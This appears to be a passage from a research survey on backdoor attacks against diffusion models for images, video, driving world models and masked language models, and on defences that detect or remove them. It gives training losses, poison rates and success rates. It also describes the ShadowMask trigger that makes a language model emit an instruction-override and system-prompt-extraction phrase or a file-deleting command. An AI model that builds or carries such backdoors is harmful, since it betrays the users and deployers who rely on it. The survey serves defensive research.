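In some attacks, the generated picture is only a step towards the attacker's goal. One such attack exploits adversarial purification, a defence that uses a diffusion model to protect an image classifier. An adversarial image contains a faint pattern that causes a classifier to mislabel it. A defender can remove this pattern by adding a moderate amount of noise to the image and having a diffusion model denoise it before passing the result to the classifier.

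Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, introduced DIFF2, an attack that makes the diffusion model preserve one such pattern. The attacker first computes a pattern r that fools a classifier of their own when they blend it faintly into any image x:

x_r = (1 − α) · x + α · r

An α of about 0.06 gave the best balance between success and visibility. The attacker then trains the diffusion model on images with and without the pattern:

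L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(x with noise, t)‖² + λ · ‖ε − ε̂(x_r with noise, t)‖²

Both terms are the ordinary loss. The model learns to treat the pattern as part of the image, so it restores the pattern instead of removing it. The attacker publishes the model, and a victim finds that it removes other adversarial patterns and installs it in front of a classifier. The attacker can then make the classifier mislabel images by adding the pattern to them.

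On CIFAR-10, the classifier misclassified only 11.6% of the triggered images after a clean diffusion model had removed the pattern. With the backdoored model, it misclassified 81.7% and assigned 78.4% to the attacker's class. Accuracy on normal images barely changed, from 89.2% to 89.0%, and accuracy on other adversarial images fell by about two points. The attacker did not need access to the victim's classifier, but had to compute the pattern on a fairly similar one. When the pattern was computed on a different kind of network, a vision transformer assigned only 10.4% of images to the attacker's class, which is about chance level.

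Diffusion models also help to certify a classifier's answers. The defender adds random noise to an image thousands of times, denoises and classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. If p_A is the share of copies with that answer and p_B the share with the next most common one, no change to the image smaller than

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.64. For triggered CIFAR-10 images, the backdoor reduced the share with a correct answer certified to a radius of 0.5 from 59.8% to 8.7%. For normal images, the share fell only from 61.4% to 59.8%.

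The paper also reports a share of 17.4% for triggered images at a radius of 1. Any image certified to a radius of 1 is also certified to 0.5, so this share can't be higher than the 8.7% at 0.5 unless the two tests used different settings, such as different amounts of noise.

DIFF2 does not fit any of *BackdoorDM*'s five target types because its output looks like the image the victim submitted, and the harm appears only in the classifier's prediction. The attack also works through poisoned data alone. When the victim fine-tuned a clean model on a dataset in which 1% of the images contained the trigger pattern, the classifier misclassified 74.9% of triggered images. No image-trigger attack in the survey table works by changing only the dataset. DIFF2 can because its trigger is in a photograph instead of the starting noise.

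### Passing a backdoor to a classifier

Developers who have too few images to train a classifier can generate more with a diffusion model. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li et al., 2025) uses this practice to carry a backdoor from the diffusion model to the classifier.

The attacker adds a trigger to the pictures of one class, such as golf balls, and trains a diffusion model on them with their correct labels. A developer downloads the model and asks for pictures of every class. The generated golf balls look normal but contain the trigger. A classifier trained on these pictures learns to associate the trigger with golf balls, so the attacker can add the trigger to any picture to make the classifier label it a golf ball.

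Lu and colleagues trained a diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10 and then trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. They compared this with adding the trigger directly to the classifier's training data. The table shows the attack's success rate against the classifier for each of five triggers.

| Trigger | All pictures of the class: direct | All: through the diffusion model | Half: direct | Half: through the diffusion model |
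|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| U-COMBAT | 97.7% | 79.8% | 93.3% | 65.2% |

"All" and "half" are how many of the target class's pictures the attacker marked before training the diffusion model. Simple patterns such as SIG's stripes survived generation, while finely detailed ones lost some of their effect. Marking only half the pictures weakened the attack much more when it went through the diffusion model, because the model then reproduced the trigger less consistently.

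The developer has little reason to be suspicious, because the classifier's accuracy on normal pictures does not fall. A classifier trained without generated pictures reached 93.8%, those trained with pictures from the fully poisoned models reached between 94.2% and 94.4%, and one trained with pictures from a clean diffusion model reached 94.5%.

The attack was harder with Stable Diffusion, which compresses pictures and tends to smooth away fine patterns. With ordinary fine-tuning, the COMBAT trigger succeeded 2.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues raised this to 46.5% by using a version of the trigger designed to survive blurring, adding loss terms that kept triggered and clean pictures apart, and training the model to keep the trigger out of other classes. The SIG trigger reached 63.7%. In these tests, they made the trigger stronger when attacking the classifier than in the diffusion model's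 training data. For COMBAT it was two and a half times as strong, though they describe the difference as slight.

These results also show a limit of the defence in the BiBadDiff paper. Pan and colleagues trained a classifier on generated pictures with mostly correct labels, but in Lu and colleagues' experiments the classifier learned the backdoor even though all the labels were correct. The share of pictures containing the pattern may explain the difference. Pan and colleagues' defence worked when few of the target class's pictures contained it, while Lu and colleagues added it to at least half.

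### TEMPO-Diffusion: bad pictures at a certain rate

TEMPO-Diffusion, by Aiken and colleagues, also attacks classifiers through generated pictures, but its model marks only some of the pictures of the chosen class. The attack starts with a backdoor in the noise and activates it without anyone supplying the trigger.

The attacker trains a model to generate pictures of a requested class, such as a type of traffic sign, and chooses one class to attack. In poisoned examples, a small trigger appears in the noise during only part of the diffusion process, for instance between steps 750 and 250 of 1,000. For the chosen class, the training target is a normal picture until the trigger appears during generation, and a picture with a small magenta square afterwards. For every other class, the target is a normal picture even when the trigger is present.

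The square appeared from ordinary noise more often when the trigger was smaller. On German traffic signs, it appeared in about 15% of the chosen class's pictures when the trigger was 4 pixels wide and in about 1% when the trigger was 8 pixels wide. A likely reason is that ordinary noise resembles a small pattern more often than a large one.

Aiken and colleagues tested three versions. In the same-class version, a request for stop signs sometimes produces a stop sign with the square. In the one-to-one version, it produces a sign of one other type with the square, and in the all-to-one version, a sign of any type with the square. The developer labels all of these as stop signs. A classifier trained on them should therefore learn to read the square as a stop sign. (The paper describes the intended error in the one-to-one version the other way round, which doesn't fit these labels.)

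The experiments used CIFAR-10, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and CALISA, a new collection of 40 types of Canadian and US signs. The middle columns show how often pictures of the chosen class contained the square, first with ordinary noise and then with the trigger. The last column gives the success rate against a classifier trained on pictures made with each sampler.

| Data | Version | DDPM: ordinary / trigger | DDIM: ordinary / trigger | Classifier: DDPM / DDIM |
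|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-to-one | 28.5% / 29.7% | 18.0% / 92.2% | 90.6% / 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same-class | 8.8% / 14.3% | 10.2% / 97.7% | 96.5% / 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-one | 15.0% / 20.3% | 11.7% / 98.4% | 95.0% / 69.4% |
| GTSRB | One-to-one | 22.3% / 23.6% | 21.9% / 29.7% | 80.3% / 98.5% |
| GTSRB | Same-class | 11.5% / 14.1% | 10.9% / 72.7% | 28.4% / 17.6% |
| GTSRB | All-to-one | 6.2% / 36.5% | 7.8% / 81.2% | 98.5% / 79.0% |
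| CALISA | One-to-one | 2.7% / 2.7% | 3.9% / 50.8% | 100% / 53.8% |
| CALISA | Same-class | 11.7% / 17.4% | 13.3% / 71.9% | 64.4% / 28.6% |
| CALISA | All-to-one | 18.4% / 23.0% | 14.8% / 75.8% | 86.9% / 96.5% |

At a rate of 2.7%, the attack on the classifier succeeded every time, even though only about 27 of the 40,000 generated CALISA pictures would contain the square. The classifiers' accuracy on clean traffic signs fell by at most about two points. On CIFAR-10, the paper's table shows a loss of one to five points, but its text gives about 12%.

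The attacker seems to have only loose control over the rate, though Aiken and colleagues say that the attacker determines it. In the table, the same trigger size and timing gave rates from 2.7% to 28.5%, depending on the data, the version and the sampler. The one-to-one attack was also imprecise, because the square made the classifiers misread other classes as well. Aiken and colleagues conclude that this version isn't yet suitable for attacking a classifier.

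### Is TEMPO-Diffusion still a backdoor?

The TEMPO-Diffusion generator does not fit the usual definition of a backdoored model, because it produces marked pictures from ordinary noise, without the trigger. With DDPM sampling, adding the trigger often makes hardly any difference.

The request for the chosen class could be called the trigger, as the word "coffee" is in another attack, but it works only some of the time and every tester would try it. Even if only 2.7% of pictures of the class contained the magenta square, a tester who looked at 100 of them would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one square. Aiken and colleagues chose a conspicuous square so that software could count it easily, and they expect real attackers to use something subtler.

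With DDIM, the hidden pattern in the noise usually raises the rate a great deal, so the generator does contain a backdoor of the usual kind, but the attack doesn't depend on anyone using it. For the attack's purpose, the generator is better described as a source of poisoned data, as is Lu and colleagues' model, which has no hidden trigger. The backdoor that matters is in the classifier, which works normally until the attacker shows it the square or the stripes. A table of attacks would therefore need to record both the model the trigger activates and the model the attacker changes.

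### Using a backdoor to protect a model

A model's owner can also use a backdoor to protect the model against theft. InviBackdoor's hidden trigger can serve as a watermark that identifies a stolen copy, but a watermark only helps after the theft. In *GoodDiffusion*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead try to make a stolen copy useless.

They reverse the usual arrangement, so the model works properly only when the input contains a secret signature and otherwise returns a warning image. Their experiments use diffusion bridge models, which start from a picture instead of noise and can sharpen, enlarge or repair it. Half the training examples pair a signed picture with the correct result, and the rest pair an unsigned picture with the warning.

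Qin and colleagues imagine an owner who licenses a model to a customer but keeps the program that creates signatures. A thief who copies the model from the customer's server therefore cannot sign pictures.

A fixed signature turned out to be easy to forge. Since the thief has the model's weights, they can search for a pattern that makes it produce good pictures. In tests on celebrity faces, the forged signature restored normal use for 98.5% of pictures in enlargement, 69.2% in repair and almost 100% in sharpening. Qin and colleagues therefore trained a second network to create a different signature k(x) for each picture x. The signed picture is

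x̃ = 0.9 · x + 0.1 · k(x)

No single pattern now works for every picture, and the thief's success rate fell to at most 0.04%, compared with at most 0.06% without any signature.

The thief's success rate counts only outputs close to the correct picture. When the thief used a forged pattern for sharpening, the model often returned a poor version of the correct picture instead of the warning image. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures closeness to the correct picture, was 20.5 decibels, compared with 5.9 for the warning image and 28.9 for an authorised user. Qin and colleagues criticise an earlier method for only lowering the quality of a thief's pictures, but their own method does something similar here.

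Authorised users also get worse results. For enlargement, FID rose from 12.7 to 16.2 on one model and from 13.4 to 28.6 on another. The model wrongly returned the warning for at most 0.25% of signed pictures.

### Has anyone used these attacks outside the laboratory?

The evidence for all of these purposes, harmful and protective, comes from experiments. None of the papers reports a real attack with a backdoored diffusion model, and the licensing arrangement for GoodDiffusion is hypothetical.

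Li and colleagues support their threat model with the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The discovery shows that attackers upload harmful files there, but not that any of the files was a backdoored diffusion model. A model file can also be malicious because it contains code that runs when someone opens it.

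## Does the classification hold for video, text and other kinds of data?

In 2024, Truong and colleagues wrote that backdoor attacks on diffusion models worked only for images, and suggested that researchers look at language, audio, 3D generation, bioinformatics and time series. Researchers have since attacked models that generate video and text. The survey table's three columns for what the attacker changes still describe most of these attacks, but its columns for trigger type and model category often have no suitable entry.

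### BadVideo: targets that develop over time

A text-to-video diffusion model treats a video as one block of numbers, with an extra dimension for time. It learns to remove noise from all the frames together, using the ordinary loss. Like a text-to-image model, it receives the prompt as a separate input.

*BadVideo* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first backdoor attack on text-to-video models. It uses an ordinary text trigger, but its targets are new. A prompt leaves most of a video unspecified, and the attack hides its content in those details, such as what a background billboard shows or how the mood of a scene changes. One target splits an offensive word in two and shows the halves in different frames. Another puts a billboard behind a man loading strawberries into a car and gradually changes it from political content to an insult. The third changes the style, so that a peaceful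 scene slowly becomes disturbing.

To make a poisoned video, the attacker has GPT-4o rewrite a caption as two captions, one for the beginning and one for the end. An image generator draws the first frame and edits it into the last, and a video model fills in the frames between them. This takes 38 seconds per video. Wang and colleagues put the total cost of the attack at $6.33 for 200 videos, but they don't include the cost of fine-tuning the model on them.

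They fine-tuned two models on 1,000 captioned videos, 200 of them poisoned, and kept the text encoders frozen. In the table, FVD is the video version of FID.

| Model | Target | Success judged by AI / by people | Prompt preserved | FVD without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | None (clean data) | 0% / 0% | 78.5% | 327 |
| LaVie | Split word | 84.3% / 92.3% | 74.2% | 353 |
| LaVie | Changing object | 86.5% / 91.6% | 72.8% | 342 |
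| LaVie | Changing style | 88.2% / 90.2% | 76.4% | 320 |
| Open-Sora | None (clean data) | 0% / 0% | 89.6% | 311 |
| Open-Sora | Split word | 80.5% / 79.5% | 72.6% | 355 |
| Open-Sora | Changing object | 81.6% / 83.3% | 71.0% | 358 |
| Open-Sora | Changing style | 96.4% / 93.5% | 74.9% | 312 |

The attack worked on both models, but on Open-Sora it also lowered prompt preservation by 15 to 19 percentage points, so triggered videos would fairly often be missing something the prompt asked for.

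Moderation software has trouble catching targets of this kind because it usually checks single frames. GPT-4o flagged 12% of the backdoored videos, and 52% when Wang and colleagues told it that harmful content might unfold over time. Two models built for moderation flagged none. The people who judged the attack's success did much better, but they knew what to look for.

In the survey table, BadVideo would have the same ticks as BAGM (text trigger, conditional model, training dataset). No column would show that BadVideo's target needs several frames. The five target types in *BackdoorDM* don't cover this either, since they all describe a single picture.

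### BadDreamer: a cyclist who disappears

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks a self-driving system's world model, which predicts what will happen next in a scene. The world model, VaViM, receives four frames from the car's front camera and predicts the next four. A second model, VaVAM, plans the car's path from VaViM's internal representation of the predicted future.

The trigger is a delivery rider in yellow approaching the car. Shuai and colleagues edited the rider into the first four frames of real driving clips and left the next four unchanged. The rider therefore disappears after the fourth frame, and VaViM learns to predict an empty road. The attacker changes nothing else, and VaVAM trains only on correct paths.

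The table shows how often VaViM erased the rider, how often VaVAM planned to keep going when it should have slowed or stopped, and how often both happened in the same scene.

| Poison rate | Rider erased | Unsafe plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

These rates are for scenes with the rider in all four input frames. When some scenes had the rider in only part of the input, the last figure fell from 86.2% to 64.8%. A quality check would not have exposed the attack, because the backdoored model had a better FID (22.8) than a model fine-tuned on clean data (29.5).

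The trigger was less specific than an attacker would want. A rider in blue led to both failures 24.6% of the time and a yellow bicycle 31.4% of the time, so a tester might notice that the system overlooks cyclists in general. The evidence on danger is also indirect, because Shuai and colleagues compared planned paths with the correct reaction in recorded clips and did not let the system drive, even in simulation. It is unclear how many scenes the rates come from, since the 28 triggered validation clips listed for the 5% model don't fit the reported percentages.

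BadDreamer doesn't strictly belong in a table of attacks on diffusion models, because VaViM converts frames into tokens and predicts them one after another, as most language models do. The attack needs only altered clips, so it would probably also work on a diffusion world model, but Shuai and colleagues did not test one. VaVAM does use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, to generate the car's path. That makes VaVAM the closest example here to a robot's control policy, but the attacker never trains it.

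### BadAction: a trigger made of movements

In interactive video generation, a user steers through a scene while the model generates it piece by piece. *BadAction* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacks one such model, Astra, which receives a starting picture, a sequence of camera movements and an optional prompt. The trigger is four movements in a row: straight ahead, a left turn, straight ahead, a right turn. The video then freezes, and the model ignores whatever the user does next.

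Astra's developers trained it with flow matching, which mixes data and noise along a straight line:

zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε

Here z₀ is a clean piece of video, ε is Gaussian noise, and t runs from 0 to 1. The network predicts the velocity ε − z₀, which is the rate at which zₜ changes as t increases. To generate video, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity backwards. The formula is a special case of the general forward process in VillanDiffusion, with a(t) = 1 − t and b(t) = t, so an attacker could try to add a trigger term to it, as VillanDiffusion does. BadAction doesn't need that term because the movements are a separate input.

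The training loss is

L = average of ‖v̂(zₜ, normal actions) − v‖² + 3 · average of ‖v̂(zₜ, triggered actions) − v_frozen‖²

where v̂ is the network's prediction, v is the correct velocity and v_frozen is the velocity that leads to a frozen video. Both terms are the ordinary loss. The attacker adds only the weight of 3, and repeating the poisoned clips in the dataset should have much the same effect. Whether BadAction deserves a tick under loss function depends on how strictly one reads the column.

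Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Astra on only 100 clips, at a poison rate of 37.5%. They counted a video as frozen if its frames after the trigger varied no more than the frames in the stillest of 100 ordinary videos. By that measure the attack succeeded 91.0% of the time, and volunteers watching the videos put the success rate at 89.6%. Five kinds of trigger in the starting picture succeeded between 26.4% and 69.4% of the time, and a text trigger succeeded 29.7% of the time.

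Wu and colleagues write that the backdoored model still works well without the trigger, but its FVD was 759.1, compared with 345.7 for the benign model. The other attacks they tested did no better, but that is little evidence of whether a user would notice. Someone who measured FVD before installing the model would see that it had more than doubled. Users might also set off the backdoor by accident, since going straight, left, straight and right is an ordinary way to explore a street. How often that happens depends on how exactly the movements have to match the trigger.

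Wu and colleagues also combined movements with triggers in the prompt and the picture. Attacks using all three succeeded 80.4% of the time. They say such a backdoor activates only when every part of the trigger is present, and they show example videos to support this. The success rates were measured with complete triggers, so they can't confirm it. In the experiments on backdoor modality collapse, however, a model trained on two triggers together usually responded to one of them alone.

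The survey table has no column for a trigger made of movements, or for the triggers used to attack diffusion models that generate graphs. A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The trigger in these attacks is a subgraph, which is neither an image nor text.

### How masking replaces noise in language models

Gaussian noise suits pixels because a pixel can become slightly brighter or darker. A word can't change slightly in that way. Masked diffusion language models therefore hide words instead of blurring them. The forward process replaces more and more tokens with a special mask token until only masks are left. If kₜ is the share of tokens still visible at time t, then each token

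- keeps its original value with probability kₜ
- is a mask with probability 1 − kₜ

kₜ falls from 1 to 0, and a masked token stays masked.

Generation starts from a row of masks. The network predicts every hidden token at once, giving a probability for each word in its vocabulary, and the sampler reveals some of them. In going from time t to an earlier time s, it reveals each masked token with probability (kₛ − kₜ) / (1 − kₜ). To get from 20% visible to 40% visible, for example, it reveals a quarter of the masks. The training loss is

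L = average of wₜ · (sum of −log p̂(correct token) over the masked positions)

where p̂ is the probability the network gives to a token and wₜ is a weight that depends on the masking schedule.

For such a model, changing the forward process means changing what the tokens turn into. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, do this in an attack called ShadowMask. Their poisoned examples contain the text that the attacker wants, and each token in them

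- keeps its original value with probability kₜ
- becomes the trigger word with probability (1 − kₜ) · ρ
- becomes a mask with probability (1 − kₜ) · (1 − ρ)

The number ρ sets the share of hidden tokens that become the trigger instead of a mask. With kₜ at 0.2 and ρ at 0.25, a fifth of all tokens are still visible, a fifth are the trigger and three fifths are masks. The loss keeps its form but also includes the positions that hold the trigger. The model thus learns to treat the trigger word as a second kind of mask and to fill it in with the attacker's text.

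ShadowMask is close to BadDiffusion, where poisoned pictures end up as noise centred on the trigger image. Sheng-Yen Chou and Pin-Yu Chen worked on both. In practice the two attacks differ greatly, though, because users of a language model type its input themselves.

### How well ShadowMask works

Cao and colleagues trained a small model with 139 million parameters on two collections of English text. One trigger, "scooted", made the model output an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and reveal the system prompt. Another, "smirked", made it output a command that deletes the user's files. When they trained the model from scratch, a poison rate of 0.1% was enough for a success rate near 100%. When they trained only about 45% of the parameters of a clean model, they needed a rate of 1%. The model never produced the target without the trigger.

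They also fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions. The "Scooted" attack succeeded 100% of the time. Another language model graded the answers to ordinary questions, and 82.0% of them passed, compared with 85.3% after clean fine-tuning.

Cao and colleagues argue that poisoning the data alone is not enough for these models. As a baseline, they trained normally on data in which some examples had the trigger in the input and the target at the start of the output. At a poison rate of 1%, this succeeded 53% of the time with a target of 36 tokens, but only 1.6% with a target of one token. ShadowMask succeeded at least 95% of the time at every target length they tried. They call the simpler method ineffective in their appendix, which overstates the result, since it worked about half the time on the long target. They designed this baseline themselves, so a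 better version may exist.

Changing the user's prompt didn't stop ShadowMask. When Cao and colleagues randomly deleted fewer than 10% of the words, the attack's success rate mostly stayed above 90%. This is roughly as expected, because deleting 5% of the words leaves a one-word trigger in place 95% of the time. Rewording the prompt reduced the success of an emoji trigger only from 100% to 94.9%, while the share of good answers fell from 82.8% to 66.4%.

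BadDLM, a second attack from May 2026, shows that the table's columns can overlap. It trains the model with an altered objective, and Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, note that this is equivalent to altering how the forward process masks tokens. One could tick the loss function, the diffusion processes or both, depending on how the attack's creators described it.

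### Removing backdoors from masked language models

Wang and colleagues' method, UNMASK, finds the trigger in a prompt and then trains the model to ignore it. The method relies on a masked model's ability to predict a missing token anywhere in a text.

For each token in the prompt, UNMASK computes two numbers. The influence is how much the model's first predictions for the answer change when a mask replaces the token, averaged over the five positions in the answer that change most. The independence is how poorly the rest of the prompt explains the token:

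independence = m / (m + c)

Here c is the probability the model gives the token when the rest of the prompt is visible, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is masked. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 in a sentence about the capital of France and 0.001 without context, its independence is about 0.001. A word whose probability drops from 0.001 to 0.0001 when the context is visible has an independence of 0.91. UNMASK multiplies influence by independence because an important word in a clean prompt also has a lot of influence, and a rare word that doesn't affect the answer is harmless. If the highest product in a prompt is above a threshold set using only clean prompts, UNMASK blocks the prompt and reports the token.

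UNMASK removes the backdoor by training a student copy of the model against a frozen teacher copy, as Rickrolling does to insert one. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions on a clean prompt, both when it receives that same prompt and when it receives the prompt with the trigger added. The training uses 512 prompts without answers and changes only a LoRA adapter.

Wang and colleagues tested 40 backdoored models made with ShadowMask and BadDLM. UNMASK detected 99.3% of the triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. The best of seven methods adapted from other kinds of model detected 54.8%. After removal, the attacks' average success rate fell from 95% to 1%. The average quality of ordinary answers barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56 on a scale of 1 to 5, although in one of the twelve groups of results it fell from 3.76 to 3.38.

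Removing a backdoor depends on knowing the trigger, and UNMASK finds the trigger only when somebody uses it. A developer who wants to clean a model before releasing it may have no triggered prompt to analyse. UNMASK also scores tokens one at a time. It still did well on multi-token triggers and on common words such as "please", but a trigger like SemBD's, which lies in the meaning of a whole prompt, might have no single token that stands out. The team includes creators of both attacks, so a test on other people's backdoors would be stronger evidence.

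The UNMASK paper calls its method the first backdoor defence for masked diffusion language models. However, *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (February 2026) had already described a defence for diffusion language models that also take images. This defence hides some of the image tokens, which can keep the trigger from working, and has the model write new answers to replace the poisoned ones in the training data. Fine-tuning on these answers then removes the backdoor, without clean data or a second model.

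### BadRSSD: attacking what a model learns

Some developers train diffusion models for the features the models learn, which a classifier can use. *BadRSSD*, from 2026, attacks one such model. The model cuts a picture into patches and uses principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the strongest patterns of variation, to reduce each patch from 768 numbers to 48. It then adds noise to those 48 numbers.

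The trigger is a small square in the bottom right corner of the input picture. The attack makes the compressed description of a triggered picture match that of a target picture throughout denoising. On poisoned examples, the loss is

L = 2 · L_PCA + 1.5 · L_image + 0.5 · L_spread

L_PCA measures the mismatch between the compressed descriptions, L_image measures the difference in pixels between the output and the target, and L_spread keeps the features of different pictures apart. The loss for clean examples combines L_spread with the model's normal loss.

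At a poison rate of 5%, the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time. Three existing defences reduced this rate by at most about three percentage points. The rate measures how often outputs look like the target picture, so on its own it doesn't show how often a classifier that uses the features would make a mistake.

BadRSSD would have ticks for the training dataset and the loss function. The column for diffusion processes is harder to fill in, because the attack also directly shifts the compressed description of poisoned pictures. The paper's supplement describes the same shift for triggered pictures at generation time. If the attack depends on that later shift, the attacker has to control generation as well as training, as with TrojDiff.

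### The new attacks on the old axes

| Attack | Trigger | Training dataset | Loss function | Diffusion processes | How the model generates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVideo | Text | ✓ | | | Diffusion (LaVie), flow matching (Open-Sora) |
| BadDreamer | Object in a video | ✓ | | | One token after another |
| BadAction | Camera movements | ✓ | Weight only | | Flow matching |
| ShadowMask | Text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Masked diffusion |
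| BadRSSD | Image | ✓ | ✓ | Unclear | Diffusion on compressed patches |

Of these, only LaVie clearly fits one of the survey's six model categories, latent diffusion. The categories describe image generators of 2024 and do not include flow matching or masking.

The link between image triggers and changed diffusion processes also does not always hold, because ShadowMask changes the processes but uses only text. The deciding factor seems to be whether the trigger is part of the data that the forward process corrupts. BadVideo's prompts and BadAction's movements reach the model as separate inputs, so neither attack changes the forward process. ShadowMask mixes its trigger into the corrupted text and has to change the process, as BadDiffusion does for images. None of these attacks targets audio, 3D shapes or time series, so they provide no direct evidence on whether this rule holds for those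 kinds of data.

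## Does an attack's category predict which defence will detect it?

A useful classification of attacks should let a defender choose which test to run. The trigger-type column in the survey's table partly does this, because most defences deal with triggers either in the starting noise or in the prompt, but it is a much poorer guide to whether the test will work.

Some defences check a model before anyone uses it, so they have to find an unknown trigger. This is practical for noise triggers, because a computer can gradually adjust a pattern of numbers until it works as a trigger. A text trigger can be any character, phrase or sentence pattern, which makes the search much harder. Most defences for text-to-image models therefore check each prompt as it arrives.

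### How Elijah reconstructs a trigger

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first method for both detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion models. The triggers in BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion all shift the average of the starting noise, and the denoiser has to carry a related shift through every step until the target appears. A defender who has the model's weights can use Elijah to search for a pattern that produces such a shift.

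Elijah searches only at step T, where generation begins, because the input there is simply noise plus the candidate trigger τ. It adjusts τ to minimise

‖average of ε̂(ε + τ, T) − λ · τ‖

The average is over many draws of the noise ε. An and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 and got the best detection with 0.5.

BadDiffusion's loss suggests why. It trains the denoiser to predict the noise plus about 0.50 times the trigger image at step 1,000, so the real trigger brings the expression close to zero. A clean denoiser should instead predict nearly its whole input, ε + τ, because almost nothing of any picture remains at that step. Its prediction should therefore average about τ rather than half of τ.

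The search returns some pattern even for a clean model, so Elijah also tests what the pattern does. It generates 16 pictures from noise with τ added and measures the average distance between pairs. If the model is backdoored, the pictures should all look like the target and the distance should be small. Elijah also measures how noisy the pictures are using total variation, which compares neighbouring pixels.

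An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. They trained a classifier on the two measures, using clean models and models backdoored by a different attack from the one being tested. It classified 98% to 100% of the models correctly. A defender who has only clean models can instead set a threshold for either measure. With thresholds that flagged 5% of the clean models, accuracy was 92% to 100%.

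To remove the backdoor, Elijah trains the model on

L = ‖ε̂(ε + τ) − ε̂_old(ε)‖ + ‖ε̂(ε) − ε̂_old(ε)‖ + ordinary loss

where ε̂_old is a frozen copy of the backdoored model. The first term makes the model treat triggered noise as the old model treated ordinary noise, and the second preserves its response to ordinary noise. These two terms disabled the real trigger within 20 updates, but another search then found a different pattern that still produced the target. An and colleagues therefore added the ordinary training loss. It needs either a tenth of the real training data or the same number of pictures that the backdoored model has generated itself.

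The full method reduced the attacks' success rates by 96% to 100%, and FID rose by 3% on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on a tenth of the data left the success rate close to 100%.

An attacker who knows that Elijah examines only step T might leave that step normal and start the shift one step later. When An and colleagues tried this, the backdoor failed because step T did not pass on the shift that the next step needed.

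### Where Elijah does worse

*Diff-Cleanse* searches for a trigger by running the whole sampler, without assuming how much of the trigger the denoiser should predict. It looks for a pattern that makes the generated pictures alike:

L = 1 − average similarity of the pictures + λ · entropy penalty

The similarity between two pictures is the cosine between the vectors an image-recognition network produces for them. The penalty rules out nearly plain pictures and random noise, because even a clean model has patterns that make all its outputs turn into such images. Without the penalty, the method classified only 51% to 75% of models correctly.

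The researchers compared this with Elijah on the same attacks. The first figure in each cell is the share of models classified correctly, and the second is how often the reconstructed trigger produced the attacker's target.

| Attack and model | Elijah | Diff-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 56% | 100% / 90% |
| BadDiffusion, faces | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, deterministic samplers, CIFAR-10 | 62% / 9% | 97% / 83% |
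| VillanDiffusion, deterministic samplers, faces | 100% / 0% | 100% / 95% |
| VillanDiffusion, NCSN | 100% / 12% | 100% / 88% |
| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion | 50% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| TrojDiff, fixed image | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

An and colleagues had reported 100% accuracy on both kinds of model where Elijah did worst here. The value of λ may explain the 62%. VillanDiffusion trains its models for deterministic samplers to predict about 1.00 times the trigger at step 1,000. A clean denoiser should do nearly the same with any pattern, so Elijah has little difference to detect at that step. The results for faces are also odd, because Elijah classified every model correctly although none of its reconstructed triggers worked.

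The type of target also affects whether a defence detects a noise trigger. Elijah compares pictures pixel by pixel, which suits a target that is always the same image. TrojDiff can also make a model produce pictures from a class, such as horses, and two pictures of horses can differ in every pixel. Diff-Cleanse identified all of these models, probably because its image-recognition network gives pictures of different horses similar vectors. The triggers it reconstructed produced the right class 71% to 73% of the time.

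Diff-Cleanse removes a backdoor by deleting the 1% to 2% of the network's channels whose importance differs most between triggered and ordinary noise, then fine-tuning the rest. This disabled the backdoors and raised FID by about 3 to 4 points. A general pruning method had to delete 7% to 13% of the channels to disable them.

TERD, from 2024, also begins by reconstructing the trigger. According to *Diff-Cleanse*, it then uses the result to check both models and individual inputs.

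Fainter triggers can weaken these defences. Han and colleagues found that the one in UIBDiffusion could get past both Elijah and TERD.

### What a text trigger does to cross-attention

A text trigger leaves the starting noise normal, so the defender has to look for traces in how the denoiser processes the prompt. Cross-attention produces a map for each token, showing how strongly the token influences each part of the picture. For the prompt "a dog on a sofa", the map for "dog" is normally strongest where the dog is.

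T2IShield, a 2024 method, relies on the other tokens' maps becoming similar to the trigger's. One version, FTT, reduces the structure of the maps to one number and compares it with a threshold. The other, CDA, uses a covariance matrix to analyse how the maps vary together.

Later detectors use related signals. DAA tracks how attention to the end-of-prompt token changes during denoising. NaviT2I hides one token at a time and measures how much the network's activations change early in generation.

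SET, the detector that Li and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, deliberately disturbs the attention. It multiplies the match between queries and keys, S, by a factor λ:

output = softmax(λ · S) · V

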